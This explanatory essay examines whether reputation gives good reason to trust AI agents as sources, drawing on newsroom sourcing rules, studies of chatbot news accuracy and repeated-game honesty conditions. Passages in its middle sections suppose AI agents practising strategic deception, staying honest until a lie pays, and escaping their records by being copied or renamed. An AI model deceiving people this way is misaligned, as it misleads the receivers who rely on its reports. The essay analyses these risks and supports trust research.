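# Reputation as a reason to trust AI agents as sources

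## What it means to trust a source for its reputation

Trusting a source for its reputation means believing its report because of how it has behaved before and what it could lose by misleading others. A source is a person or AI agent that supplies a report others cannot fully check before acting on it, and a receiver is one that decides whether to believe the report and act on it. The source's reputation is what receivers believe about it because of its past conduct, together with the future dealings that depend on that belief. Newsrooms have rules for judging human sources this way. AI agents, which are language models that use instructions, tools and memory to act over many steps, now supply the same kind of report to people and other agents. Nobody has settled whether an AI agent's reputation can give a receiver good reason to believe its reports.

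Before the 2026 US midterm elections, Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave voter registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. A voter could have checked the dates with an election office, but then there would have been little point in asking Claude. A voter who relied on the answer would have learned of the error after the deadline had passed. The answer was part of a test of seven AI chatbots by Dewey Square Group for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. McQue (2026) reported the test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, says that in October 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter,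 such as by sending them to vote on the wrong day. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

A company faces the same choice as the voter when its purchasing agent receives a delivery promise from a supplier's agent. An engineer faces it too when an agent reports that its work is finished.

### Informing and disciplining

A reputation can help a receiver in two ways. The source's past conduct is evidence about its future conduct, and the prospect of losing future dealings gives the source a reason to behave well. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026), a paper on language model agents and reputation, describes both effects on familiar platforms. On eBay, accumulated feedback lets strangers estimate how a seller will behave, and sellers with strong histories command higher prices. On Uber, a driver whose rating falls below a threshold may lose access to the platform.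 Reputation works as a loop in which other people judge what the source does, their judgments accumulate in a record under its name, the record affects who deals with the source next, and those dealings produce new conduct to judge.

Reputation can provide information without discipline, or discipline without information. A kitchen thermometer that has read two degrees high at every check has an informative record, because the cook can subtract two degrees, but no threat of replacement will make it more accurate. Dellarocas (2005), in *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard*, considered the opposite case, in which everyone already knows the sellers' costs and abilities. Buyers learn nothing from these sellers' records about what sort of seller they face, but a public record still gives sellers a reason to make an effort that buyers cannot observe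 perfectly.

Economists call the underlying problems adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection arises when one side hides a quality that already exists, and information helps against it. In an example from *Reputation Feedback and Trust in Online Platforms*, an Airbnb host knows that the apartment is defective and misrepresents it. Moral hazard arises when quality depends on actions the other side cannot observe, and discipline helps against it.

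How much reputation helps by informing receivers, and how much by disciplining sources, is an empirical question. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency*, studied what happened on eBay when reports about sellers became more accurate. If the better reports had worked by exposing bad sellers, more of those sellers should have left the market. The study found no such increase, and concluded that outcomes improved mainly because sellers behaved better. This is one marketplace, and its sellers are people and firms with income at stake. Still, if discipline accounts for most of the improvement there, a record that only informs receivers about AI agents may help much less than the comparison with eBay suggests.

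### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of the receiver, while trustworthiness is a property of the source. Koloff, writing in *Rebuilding trust* as a standards editor at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, makes this distinction for journalism. People can trust a source because it is familiar or shares their outlook, but its trustworthiness depends on its standards and the quality of its reporting. A reputation is useful to the receiver only to the extent that it helps them match their trust to the source's trustworthiness.

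Trust in AI assistants looks only loosely connected to their reputation. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarises a nine-country survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. It reports that 72% of people who used AI for news trusted it, and 75% of those who used it to answer factual questions trusted the answers. Yet only 21% gave greater reliability than other sources as a reason for using AI, while 64% named faster and easier answers. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* cites a lower figure from the institute's separate Digital News Report, in which 44% of those who use chatbots for news trusted them. The difference may partly reflect the wording of the questions and the choice of countries. The Digital News Report also found that only 4% of users regularly click through to the original source. This matters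 because errors that no one notices don't affect a source's reputation.

### What an AI agent consists of

An agent has several parts, and different people control them. The model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it turns input into output. The instructions are text that sets the model's role and the rules it should follow. Tools let it search the web, run code or send messages, and memory holds information stored from earlier work. An agent's configuration is everything that determines how it behaves, which includes its weights, instructions, tools and stored memory.

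The developer is the company that trained the underlying model, and the operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent. OpenAI is both the developer and the operator of ChatGPT. If a bank runs a customer-service agent on OpenAI's model, the bank is the operator and OpenAI is the developer.

Every part of an agent's configuration can change between two conversations while its name stays the same. The developer can replace the weights, and the operator can rewrite the instructions, withdraw a tool or wipe the memory. The receiver may hear nothing about it. Losing a single tool can make an agent a much worse source for a receiver who has come to rely on it. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots multiple-choice questions about the day's news. In one comparison, the models scored between 89% and 97% with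 web search on, but only between 51% and 61% with it off. Hu and colleagues go further and argue that agents of this kind cannot carry a reputation at all.

### Where agents already serve as sources

The most common use is answering questions. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that weekly use of generative AI in six countries rose from 18% of people in 2024 to 34% in 2025, and Simon gives 51% for 2026. In the 2026 survey, 38% had used AI in the past week to get information and 9% had used it for news, up from 3% two years earlier. In Britain, one person in five uses AI to access news, according to a survey by the media regulator Ofcom, reported in Ponsford's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026). Many people also receive AI answers without looking for them. During the week, 57% had seen one in a search engine.

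Agents also report on their own work. A programmer who gives a task to a coding agent gets back a summary of what it changed and whether the tests passed, and often reads the summary instead of the code. The agent is then a source about itself, and it has the only first-hand account of what happened. This use is still uncommon among the general public. Simon reports that 14% of respondents had used an agent for a real task in the past week and that 67% had not used one at all.

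The receiver may also be another agent. Hu and colleagues write that people now delegate work such as booking travel, negotiating contracts and coordinating supply chains to agents, and they expect these agents to meet unfamiliar agents offering services. They also point to several registries and scoring schemes, some already proposed under the slogan "Know Your Agent", that would attach a track record to each agent.

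### How often AI assistants misreport the news

News answers are the best-measured of these uses. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, while 20% had significant problems of accuracy. Gemini raised the total, with a significant issue in 76% of its answers. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in an earlier BBC round to 37% in this one. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks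 that protect public service media* (2026).

In May 2026, *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with web search on 3,135 prompts about politics and current events. An AI judge then extracted the checkable claims from each answer and looked for evidence against them.

| Model | Answers with at least one false claim | Checkable claims per answer | Share of claims false |
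|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.9% | 13.9 | 0.85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 11.5 | 3.07% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 17.0 | 4.30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 19.0 | 3.62% |

When an answer makes 17 claims, a false-claim rate of about four in a hundred is enough to make about four in ten answers faulty. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because the judge tended to reject claims that human experts accepted. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, scoring 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The ranking may also be unreliable, because Wilde and colleagues built the judge from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and a judge may miss mistakes that it would make itself.

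Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting in February 2026. The chatbots chose the right answer from five options 88% of the time. In a one-day check, removing the options lowered accuracy from 87% to about 70%. When questions contained a subtle false premise, of the sort a user might introduce by misremembering a story, models that had scored 88% to 96% on sound questions scored between 19% and 70%.

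Chatbots sometimes compare well with other ways of finding things out. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

These studies give some reason to care which assistant is answering. Bot Mutiny reports that accuracy in the voting test depended more on the chatbot than on the question. It found that ChatGPT gave wrong or outdated information one time in ten, and Claude one time in three. Whether an answer looks credible is a poor substitute for the assistant's record of accuracy. In NewsBench, Claude cited the most credible sources on average, but two in five of its answers contained a false claim.

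An error can also damage the reputation of the wrong party. In the EBU study, Gemini presented material from a satirical Radio France programme as fact and attributed it to Radio France. In separate BBC research, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

### Mistakes and lies

An assistant can make many errors without lying. An honest mistake is a false report from a source that was trying to be accurate, or at least had no use for the falsehood. A source lies when it contradicts what it has grounds to believe because the receiver's false belief would serve some end. To tell the two apart in an AI agent, one can ask what information it had and what the false report would achieve, without deciding whether it has beliefs in the human sense.

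Most of the errors that Suzgun and colleagues examined look like honest mistakes. In 38.8% of the 1,497 errors, the chatbot failed to find relevant material, and in 32.7% it found a different source with different details. For example, one question came from a BBC Hindi article that put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant mariners, but a chatbot that found English sources repeated their figure of 10–12%. In a further 8.2% of cases, the model had the evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. Those cases are less clear, but nothing suggests that the wrong answers served a purpose.

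Reputation works differently for honest mistakes than for lies. Honest mistakes tend to recur in the same places, such as local stories and questions in Hindi, so a record of past mistakes is a fair guide to where the next ones will occur. The threat of lost business can reduce them only if someone, usually the operator or developer, can repair the search tool or the model. A lie is a choice, so the threat deters it directly, provided that the lie is worth less to the source than the future business it puts at risk.

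### Three difficulties for AI agents

Copying an AI agent weakens the link between a record and the agent that earned it. An operator can run a thousand copies of one configuration, or retire a name with a bad record and bring the same configuration back under a new name. One copy's conduct may be good evidence of how the others behave, but it is unclear which copies, if any, a bad rating punishes.

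The horizon, or how long a source expects to keep dealing under the same name, may also be short. An operator can create an agent for a single task and delete it afterwards. Such an agent has no later dealings to protect, though its operator may have many.

Strategic deception is harder to detect. A strategic source tells the truth only while doing so serves its own ends, so its record can be identical to an honest source's until it first deceives. The error rates from the EBU and from Wilde and colleagues are little help in detecting it, since those assistants had nothing evident to gain from a false answer about tariffs or an earthquake.

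## How reporters use a source's record

Reporters regularly take information from people who have reason to mislead them, and newsrooms have written guidelines for this. The source's record is only one of the considerations. Steele's *Guidelines for Evaluating Sources*, a checklist for the US broadcast news association RTDNA, starts with how the source knows what they claim to know and how the reporter could confirm it. The source's past reliability comes later, followed by their motive and what they have to gain or lose. The 2008 edition of the Reuters handbook had a shorter list for unnamed sources: "track record, position and motive".

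### Questioning the source

A good record is of little use if the source wasn't in a position to know. Clark Mollenhoff, a journalism professor, argued in Nieman Reports' *The Fiction of Janet Cooke and the Pulitzer Prize Surprise* (1981) that one direct witness with no ulterior motive and a strong record of credibility is better than five people passing on hearsay. He was writing after The Washington Post published an invented story about an eight-year-old heroin addict. He also objected to the common practice of looking for a second source by repeating what the first one said and asking whether it is right. People who like to seem well informed, or just want to be helpful, will say yes. Police rarely reveal what they already know to an informant. They make the informant describe what happened in physical detail, so they can check it against other evidence.

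Byrd (2002), in a checklist for the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, suggests judging a source's motives by imagining how they would react if told the story won't run tomorrow. A source who cares about the public good shouldn't mind much, but one who wants to damage somebody might. The checklist also suggests asking whether the source would come forward if someone sued the outlet, which shows how much they would risk on the story being true. The Online News Association's *Confidential sources* advises more caution with an eager source who approaches the reporter than with a reluctant one the reporter had to persuade.

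A source's record is a good guide only to their conduct under similar conditions. Mollenhoff warned that a witness who is reliable on one subject may mislead a reporter when their own interests or their family's are involved. He added that many public officials who are reliable on the record will spread malicious misinformation in confidence. He was judging from experience and gave no figures, but officials do have less to lose when they speak in confidence, because a false statement can then hurt their standing only with the few people who know where it came from, rather than with everyone who hears it.

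New sources have no record with the reporter. Byrd suggests asking them, "What am I going to find out about you?" The Online News Association recommends checking their credentials. Sometimes the source can name someone the reporter already trusts who will vouch for them. The association also notes that confirming some of what a source says gives a reporter more confidence in the rest. That is reasonable with an honest source, but a careful liar will make sure the parts a reporter can check are true.

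### Who knows an unnamed source

A source who is unnamed in a story can still have a reputation to lose with the reporter. According to the Online News Association, few if any news stories use information from people whose identity the newsroom doesn't know. A tip from a stranger who refuses to give a name can start an investigation, but it is not enough to publish on. Grotto, a reporter at ProPublica Illinois, gives the example of "Deep Throat", the unnamed source in The Washington Post's reporting on the Watergate scandal. The public learned only in 2005 that he was Mark Felt, a senior FBI official, but the reporter Bob Woodward had known who he was from the start. Felt could therefore build or lose a reputation with Woodward while remaining unknown to readers.

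Many newsrooms also require an editor to know who an unnamed source is. In WNYC's *Says Who*, the standards editor of The New York Times described a new rule that at least one editor must know the identity of every unnamed source the paper quotes. Poynter (2016) reported a later policy that required this before publication. The Associated Press' *AP News Values and Principles* (2024) allows anonymity only for sources who insist on it for a valid reason and have vital information that the agency can't get another way. The agency must also be confident that the source is reliable and in a position to know. A manager has to approve any use of material from an anonymous source, and the agency routinely asks for more than one independent source, according to the Associated Press' *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*.

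Reuters told its journalists that a source's agreement is with Reuters, not with the reporter. An editor who knows who the source is can ask about them without sharing the reporter's fear of losing them. Steele and Byrd both list that fear as a danger to the reporter's judgment. If the reporter leaves, the newsroom can keep the source's record.

When an outlet withholds a source's name, readers have to rely on the outlet's reputation instead. Reuters accepted sole responsibility for the accuracy of what its unnamed sources said. Grotto writes that wrong information from a source can damage a reporter's career and the organisation's credibility. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* cites a 2020 Pew Research Center survey in which 68% of Americans said an anonymous source had at least some influence on whether they found a story credible.

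These rules can fail when people treat approval of a source as approval of everything the source says. In November 2022 the Associated Press, citing one "senior U.S. intelligence official", reported that Russian missiles had killed two people in Poland, a NATO member. The missiles were probably Ukrainian air defence weapons. According to *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error* (Bauder, 2022), the reporter told colleagues that a senior manager had vetted the source, but the manager said he hadn't known that the reporter was using the source for this story. Staff briefly discussed whether they needed a second source. The agency corrected the story the next day and fired the reporter. The official's name never appeared, so any loss of reputation would have fallen only on the agency.

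### After a false tip

Reporters usually punish a source who gives false information by dropping them. *Steven Holmes on Sources and Reliability* tells student journalists that a source who is wrong once may have made a mistake, but if it happens again, they should start to doubt the source and move on to another. The reporter doesn't have to prove that the source lied. Being dropped matters much more to a press officer who needs coverage every week than to someone who wanted to get one story out.

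A harsher penalty is to publish the name of a source who lied. Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel wrote in a 2001 textbook, quoted by Common Dreams (2017), that a growing number of journalists supported this because sources agree to be truthful in return for anonymity. The public editor of The New York Times took the same view in *Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2004), arguing that readers are the victims of the lie and that the paper's contract with them comes first.

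The Society of Professional Journalists writes that most journalists would say it is never right to break a promise to a source, even one who has behaved badly. It discusses a lawyer who leaked grand jury testimony about steroids in sport to the San Francisco Chronicle. The lawyer then tried to get the case against his clients dismissed because of the leak, and kept quiet while a judge ordered the two reporters jailed for protecting their source. Other journalists would warn sources beforehand that a lie might make them reconsider the promise. The Online News Association recommends discussing in advance what will happen if the source is lying. Without such an agreement, a source has no firm reason to expect to lose their anonymity for lying.

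Naming the source can also punish the wrong person. The Providence Journal retracted a story about a confrontation between police officers at a memorial service, blamed the errors on its unnamed source, a retired officer, and named him. In *Providence Journal identified its own anonymous source, Will police officer sue?*, he told iMediaEthics that his information was accurate and that he had made clear which parts he knew first-hand. He had spoken to the paper by phone, so he had no record to prove it. A newspaper has an interest in blaming a source for what may have been its own mistake, and outsiders could not tell who was right.

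### How much reporters rely on the record

Interviews with reporters from nine leading Israeli news organisations give some idea of how closely reporters follow the guidance. Soon after publication, the reporters reconstructed how they had handled each of the 1,870 sources behind 840 news items. They also rated how trustworthy each source was, and the interviewer compared these ratings with what the reporters had done, such as cross-checking a claim or attributing it to the source. If the ratings guided their work, reporters should have treated the sources they trusted differently from the ones they didn't.

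Reporters tended to stay with sources they considered more credible, most of whom they had used before, and more readily accepted what those sources told them. Yet they gave substantial space to even the least credible sources, sometimes without cross-checking. They also rated the credibility of sources who had no record with them. These findings come from reporters' own accounts, which may make their work look more careful than it was.

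*Trusting others* (2020) separated reporters' judgments of the source from their judgments of the content of the claim. Using qualitative and quantitative methods, it found that journalists could tell the two apart but normally relied on their view of the source, as a kind of "autopilot". They examined both only in complicated cases. The split between these two approaches was close to a Pareto distribution, often summed up as 80 to 20.

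Relying on trusted sources saves a lot of checking, and a newsroom could hardly work without it. But reporters then check these sources least, which suits a source who stays honest until a lie is worth telling. People without a record are also less likely to be heard, and they can't build a record until they are. *Trusting others* found partial support for the idea that traditional standards of credibility exclude nontraditional voices. Byrd asks reporters to treat inexperienced sources sensitively and to explain that certain questions are routine for everyone.

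### The Iraqi defectors

Before the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, many leading news organisations reported that Saddam Hussein had secret weapons programmes and was training terrorists. Some of their most alarming stories came from defectors they met through the Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group led by Ahmad Chalabi. In *How Chalabi Played the Press*, McCollam (2004) examined 108 stories that the INC told the US Congress had used its material. About a quarter had little to do with the group's campaign to remove Hussein, and a few of those questioned its evidence. The rest advanced almost every claim that later became part of the US government's case for war. The Defense Intelligence Agency later concluded that almost everything the INC's programme had given the government was useless.

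Chalabi had a reputation to lose, since he had been an occasional named source for The New York Times since at least 1991, according to *The Times and Iraq* (2004), an editors' note on the paper's own coverage. But the claims came from the defectors, whom the reporters were usually meeting for the first time. "We provided defectors. We take no position on them," the INC's spokesman told McCollam. The INC could therefore use its contacts to get reporters to listen to the defectors without risking its own reputation on what they said.

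The defectors had little reason to care what reporters would think of them later, since a defector desperate for refuge in the West needed people to believe him only once. Rose (2004), in *Iraqi defectors tricked us with WMD lies*, describes one such defector, whose account of Iraqi weapons he had published in Vanity Fair and later came to see as "well-researched lies".

Chalabi may have thought the war mattered more than his credibility. Rose quotes him as telling the Daily Telegraph in February 2004 that his group had been "entirely successful" because Hussein was gone, and that what it had said before was not important. An INC spokesman later said the remarks were not meant seriously. His group did lose its US government payments for information in May 2004, but that was more than a year after the invasion.

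Chalabi's existing reputation should have made reporters cautious, and some were. Chris Hedges, who interviewed INC defectors for The New York Times, told McCollam that he had never trusted Chalabi but thought an untrustworthy man might still know something. Hedges tried to vet the defectors through Washington and heard nothing against them. Michael Isikoff of Newsweek met one of the same defectors, found he had no way to evaluate the story, and didn't write about it.

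Checking was very hard before the war because UN inspectors had left Iraq in 1998 and US intelligence knew almost nothing about what was happening there. In December 2001 The New York Times ran a front-page story in which a defector, Adnan Ihsan Saeed al-Haideri, said he had worked on secret weapons facilities. American officials could not take him back to the sites until early 2004, when they found no evidence of weapons programmes. Even when checking became possible, the paper didn't always do it. It never followed up on an Iraqi scientist whose claims it had put on the front page in April 2003.

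Reporters also had confirmation that looked independent but may not have been. US officials who wanted to intervene eagerly confirmed the exiles' accounts, and the administration later admitted that it had sometimes fallen for the exiles' misinformation. Rose took the defectors' stories to several experts, who found them credible. He later realised that the experts' views might have come from the same tainted sources, which would have made them "an echo chamber".

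The defectors were known to strongly want Hussein removed, and many stories disclosed that the INC had arranged the interviews. But The New York Times acknowledged that it hadn't always weighed the defectors' accounts against this motive. Other outlets repeated the al-Haideri story largely without its qualifications.

Some of the false reporting came from sources other than defectors and exiles. The Times's story that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to make nuclear fuel came from what its editors called the best American intelligence sources available. Those sources had good positions and a lot to lose, but intelligence agencies disagreed about what the tubes were for. The risk of losing their reputation does little to stop people from passing on a mistake they believe.

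### The CBS documents

In September 2004 the CBS programme *60 Minutes Wednesday* reported that President George W. Bush had received special treatment in the Texas Air National Guard during the Vietnam War. The report relied partly on memos that CBS could not authenticate. CBS (2005) published its response to an independent panel's investigation, which describes how the memos got on air.

The segment's producer, Mary Mapes, had recently broken the story of prisoner abuse at Abu Ghraib. The panel found that, because of that record, her colleagues deferred to her far more than they should have. Her team described the source of the documents as "unimpeachable" and not biased against Bush, and managers made little or no attempt to identify the source. Managers also accepted her assurance that experts had authenticated the documents. Only one of the four experts had tentatively authenticated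 one signature, and all four had warned that nobody could authenticate documents from photocopies. A defence of the panel's work in The New York Review of Books adds that the immediate source could not vouch for the documents, and that nobody had found or spoken to whoever was behind them.

Managers were therefore relying on the producer's reputation instead of the source's. They didn't know enough about the source to say what record the person had or what they might lose. Mapes had a great deal to lose, and CBS fired her and asked three other people to resign. The threat of losing her job may have failed to prevent the error because she was convinced that the story was true. CBS said that she had ignored information that cast doubt on it. The panel found no basis for accusing the team of political bias, but it did find that CBS had rushed the segment onto the air to beat competitors.

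CBS responded by putting a standards executive in charge of reviewing confidential sources. It also said that, when appropriate, senior managers must know an unnamed source's name and relevant background.

### Which conditions AI agents meet

Reporters who judge a source by their record need to be able to identify the source, check later whether the source was right, drop sources who prove unreliable, confirm claims independently and see the source's motive. AI agents partly meet some of these conditions, but none reliably.

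To rely on a source's record, a reporter has to know that today's source is the same person who was right last year. AI agents don't meet this condition, because the configuration behind an agent's name can change without the receiver knowing. The company behind the agent is usually known and might vouch for its reports, as a newspaper does for an unnamed source, but the receiver would then be relying on the company's reputation instead of the agent's.

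People can often check an agent's report later. A voter can look up a registration deadline, and a programmer can rerun the tests. Both are far easier than inspecting a weapons site in Iraq. An operator can also store every report an agent makes, so the agent's record could be more complete than a reporter's memory of a source. But receivers rarely check, and few people who get news from chatbots regularly click through to the original source.

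Excluding an AI agent works only in part. A user can stop using an assistant, and a company can refuse to deal with a supplier's agent. But an agent can return under a new name more easily than a person whom a newsroom has dropped. Dropping an agent protects the receiver from it only under that name. The operator may lose some business, but the agent won't necessarily behave any differently.

Reporters can confirm an agent's claim independently by checking it against something other than a similar agent. Two agents that run on the same model or read the same web pages can repeat the same error, much as Rose's experts may have done. A delivery that arrives or an election office's own notice is better evidence. Columbia Journalism Review's *What Do Journalists Owe Their Sources* points out that AI-generated content often separates information from its source, which makes it harder to tell whether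 two answers come from the same place.

People can identify an agent's motive only in simple cases. For example, a buyer can assume that a supplier's agent serves the supplier, and discount its promises accordingly. But users of a general assistant normally don't see the operator's instructions or what the developer rewarded in training. Byrd's question about delaying the story is also less useful here, because an operator can instruct an agent to seem patient regardless of the operator's real aims.

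## Why future dealings can make honesty pay

A newsroom's threat to drop a source after a false tip deters only sources who want to be heard again. How well it works depends on how much they gain from being believed, how long they expect to keep gaining it, how likely a lie is to be discovered, and how much the lie is worth to them. The theory of repeated games combines these factors into one inequality, which gives the most valuable lie the threat can deter.

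### The honesty condition

Suppose a source reports to the same receivers every week and earns v, in money, orders or access, each week they believe it. One week, it could gain an extra g by lying. With probability p, someone discovers the lie and traces it to the source. The receivers then ignore the source for good, so it earns nothing more from them. The discount factor δ is the weight the source gives to next week compared with this week, including the chance that there is a next week.

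An honest source can look forward to earnings worth δv next week, δ²v the week after, and so on. The series adds up to δv/(1 − δ). A lie puts all of this at risk with probability p, so its expected cost is p times the total. Honesty pays if the gain from the lie is no greater than that cost:

g ≤ pδv/(1 − δ)

The honesty condition compares what a source gains from a lie with the future earnings the lie puts at risk. With weekly earnings of v = 1 and δ = 0.95, the source's future dealings are worth 0.95/0.05, or 19 weeks of earnings. If every lie is discovered, honesty pays unless the lie is worth more than 19 weeks of earnings. If only one lie in five is discovered, the limit falls to 3.8 weeks.

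A source might instead plan to lie every week until someone catches it. It would then earn v + g each week and survive to the next with probability 1 − p, so its total would be (v + g)/(1 − δ(1 − p)). If one lie in five is caught and each lie gains 3, the total is about 16.7, compared with 20 for an honest source. If each lie gains 5, the liar's total is 25. The liar and the honest source get the same total when g is 3.8, which is also the limit for a single lie.

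Honest mistakes lower the limit if receivers can't distinguish them from lies. Let q be the chance that an honest report gets the source dropped. The limit becomes (p − q)δv/(1 − δ(1 − q)), because an honest source will probably be dropped eventually and so has less to protect. If q is one in twenty, the limit falls from 19 to about 9.3 if receivers discover every lie, and from 3.8 to about 1.5 if they discover one in five. Even the most accurate model in NewsBench made mistakes more often than one time in twenty. Receivers who dropped an assistant after any false claim would soon drop all of them, and the assistants' operators would have little reason to prefer honesty. Receivers who forgive a first error, as Holmes advises student journalists to do, avoid this problem, but they also let a liar tell one lie without being dropped.

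### Checking and large stakes

The limit rises in proportion to p, so catching twice as many lies lets the threat deter lies worth twice as much. A receiver with a rough idea of what a lie would be worth can use the condition to work out how often lies need to be caught. With the same numbers as before, deterring a lie worth 2 requires a p of about 11%, and deterring one worth 10 requires 53%. Occasional spot checks are therefore enough for routine reports, as long as the source can't predict which ones the receiver will check, because p is zero for any report the source knows won't be checked.

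Checking afterwards cannot deter a lie worth more than 19. A source with a good record and a lot of future business may still lie if the stakes are large enough, so the receiver has to verify a high-stakes report before acting on it. Chalabi may have seen the removal of Saddam Hussein as a stake that large.

Receivers can raise p by sharing what they find. Suppose each receiver has a 4% chance of catching a lie. If the source lies to a single receiver, the limit is 0.76 of a week's earnings. If it tells the same lie to 50 receivers who check independently and warn each other, the chance that at least one of them catches it is 87%, and the limit rises to about 16.5 weeks' earnings. Many readers can expose a false claim in a newspaper, but a chatbot's answer often has only one reader, who may never compare it with anyone else's.

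The v in the condition covers only earnings that depend on being believed. A source that would earn just as much after being caught has a v of zero, so any lie that brings an immediate profit pays overall. A company whose customers can't easily switch to another assistant is close to this position.

### Why receivers have to carry out the threat

The condition assumes that receivers believe the source until they catch it lying, and then stop believing it. In game theory, a set of strategies is an equilibrium if nobody can do better by changing only their own. It can be an equilibrium for the source to report honestly and receivers to believe it, but also for the source to send worthless reports and receivers to ignore them. The source gains nothing by being honest if receivers never listen, and they have no reason to listen if its reports are worthless.

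Dropping a source for good after one lie is a "grim trigger" strategy, which Conitzer, in *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, describes as cooperating for as long as everyone else does and then defecting forever. He also summarises the folk theorem, which says that players who are patient enough can always sustain cooperation through such threats. The theorem doesn't show that players will arrive at cooperation.

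Receivers may also be reluctant to carry out the threat, because a source who has lied can still have useful information. If receivers take a liar back after ten weeks, the limit in the example falls from 19 to 7.6. If they drop the liar for good but need ten extra weeks to hear about the lie, the limit is 11.4, and the source can lie again during the delay. Conitzer reports simulations in which news of a defection had to travel through a random network. The groups switched abruptly between complete cooperation and complete defection as the benefit of cooperating and the players' patience varied.

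A receiver who trusts everyone weakens sources' incentive to be honest with anyone. *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires, 2025) modelled populations that mix artificial agents, whose strategy never changes, with simulated humans, who tend to copy the most successful strategy. When the artificial agents helped everyone, the simulated humans learned to stop helping. Artificial agents promoted cooperation only when they helped players with a good reputation and refused those with a bad one. Similarly, purchasing agents that accept any supplier's promise could make broken promises more profitable, and buyers who do check would then meet more of them.

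### When third parties hear about it

Many sources deal with each receiver only once, so a receiver they mislead can't punish them. The threat of punishment then has to come from other people who hear about the lie. Cooperation that third parties sustain this way is called indirect reciprocity.

Researchers usually study the effect of reputation with a donation game. A donor can give up c to give a recipient a larger benefit b, and the two never meet again. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1998 that cooperation can last only if the chance of knowing a partner's record exceeds c/b. In a simple version of the argument, everyone helps unless they know that their partner has refused to help others. Over one turn in each role, a player who helps gets b − c. A player who refuses gives up nothing but receives help only from partners who don't know its record, so it gets (1 − q)b if partners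 know the record with probability q. Helping is better when b − c > (1 − q)b, which means q > c/b. If the donor gives up 1 to give the recipient 5, partners must know the record more than one time in five.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar threshold for patience. In its game, recipients tell everyone how the donor behaved, and players alternate between the two roles. A player who always helps loses c now, receives b in the next round, loses c again in the round after that, and so on. The discounted total is (δb − c)/(1 − δ²). A player who refuses once loses nothing but never receives help again, so its total is zero. Helping is at least as good when δ is at least c/b. The paper also proves that universal refusal remains an equilibrium however patient the players are.

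The proof requires recipients to report truthfully, but they have only a weak reason to do so. A recipient's future depends on how it behaves as a donor, not on what it says about others. It neither gains nor loses by lying, so even a small bribe could change its report. Relying on gossip to keep a source honest therefore requires the people who gossip about it to be honest too.

### What eBay sellers have to lose

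The value of an established name can be measured. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, ran a controlled experiment with an experienced dealer in vintage postcards. He sold matched pairs of lots, one under his usual name and the other under new names. Buyers were willing to pay more under his usual name, by 8.1% of the selling price. Because he was the seller in both cases and the lots were matched, the difference came from the name.

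If the dealer ruined his reputation and had to start again under a new name, he would lose the 8.1% premium on each sale. If δ is, for example, 0.95 from one sale to the next, the future premiums are worth 19 times 8.1%, or about one and a half times the price of a lot. Taking a buyer's money and sending nothing would gain him roughly the price of one lot. By the honesty condition, this would be profitable only if the chance of ruining his reputation was less than about two in three.

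Buyers don't always impose the penalty. The 2003 version of *The Value of Reputation on eBay* describes a second experiment, in which items listed under new names with one or two negative ratings sold for no less than items listed under new names without any, even though the names had few positive ratings to offset the negative ones.

In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) followed eBay sellers over time and found a larger effect on how much they sold. Sales grew by 5% a week before a seller's first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week afterwards. Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage. An earlier version of the paper attributes the faster arrival to sellers putting in less effort once their reputation has fallen. That fits the honesty condition, since a seller with less to lose has less reason to behave well. But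 the ratings alone can't rule out that buyers became more willing to complain about a seller whom someone else had already criticised.

Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Some of them may have returned under another name. For any who did, a bad rating didn't end their business, as the honesty condition assumes, or lead them to improve.

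### Language-model agents with a reputation system

Several research groups have tested whether reputation has similar effects on AI agents. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a system called RepuNet for groups of 20 agents. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Some had instructions to put the group first, and others to put themselves first.

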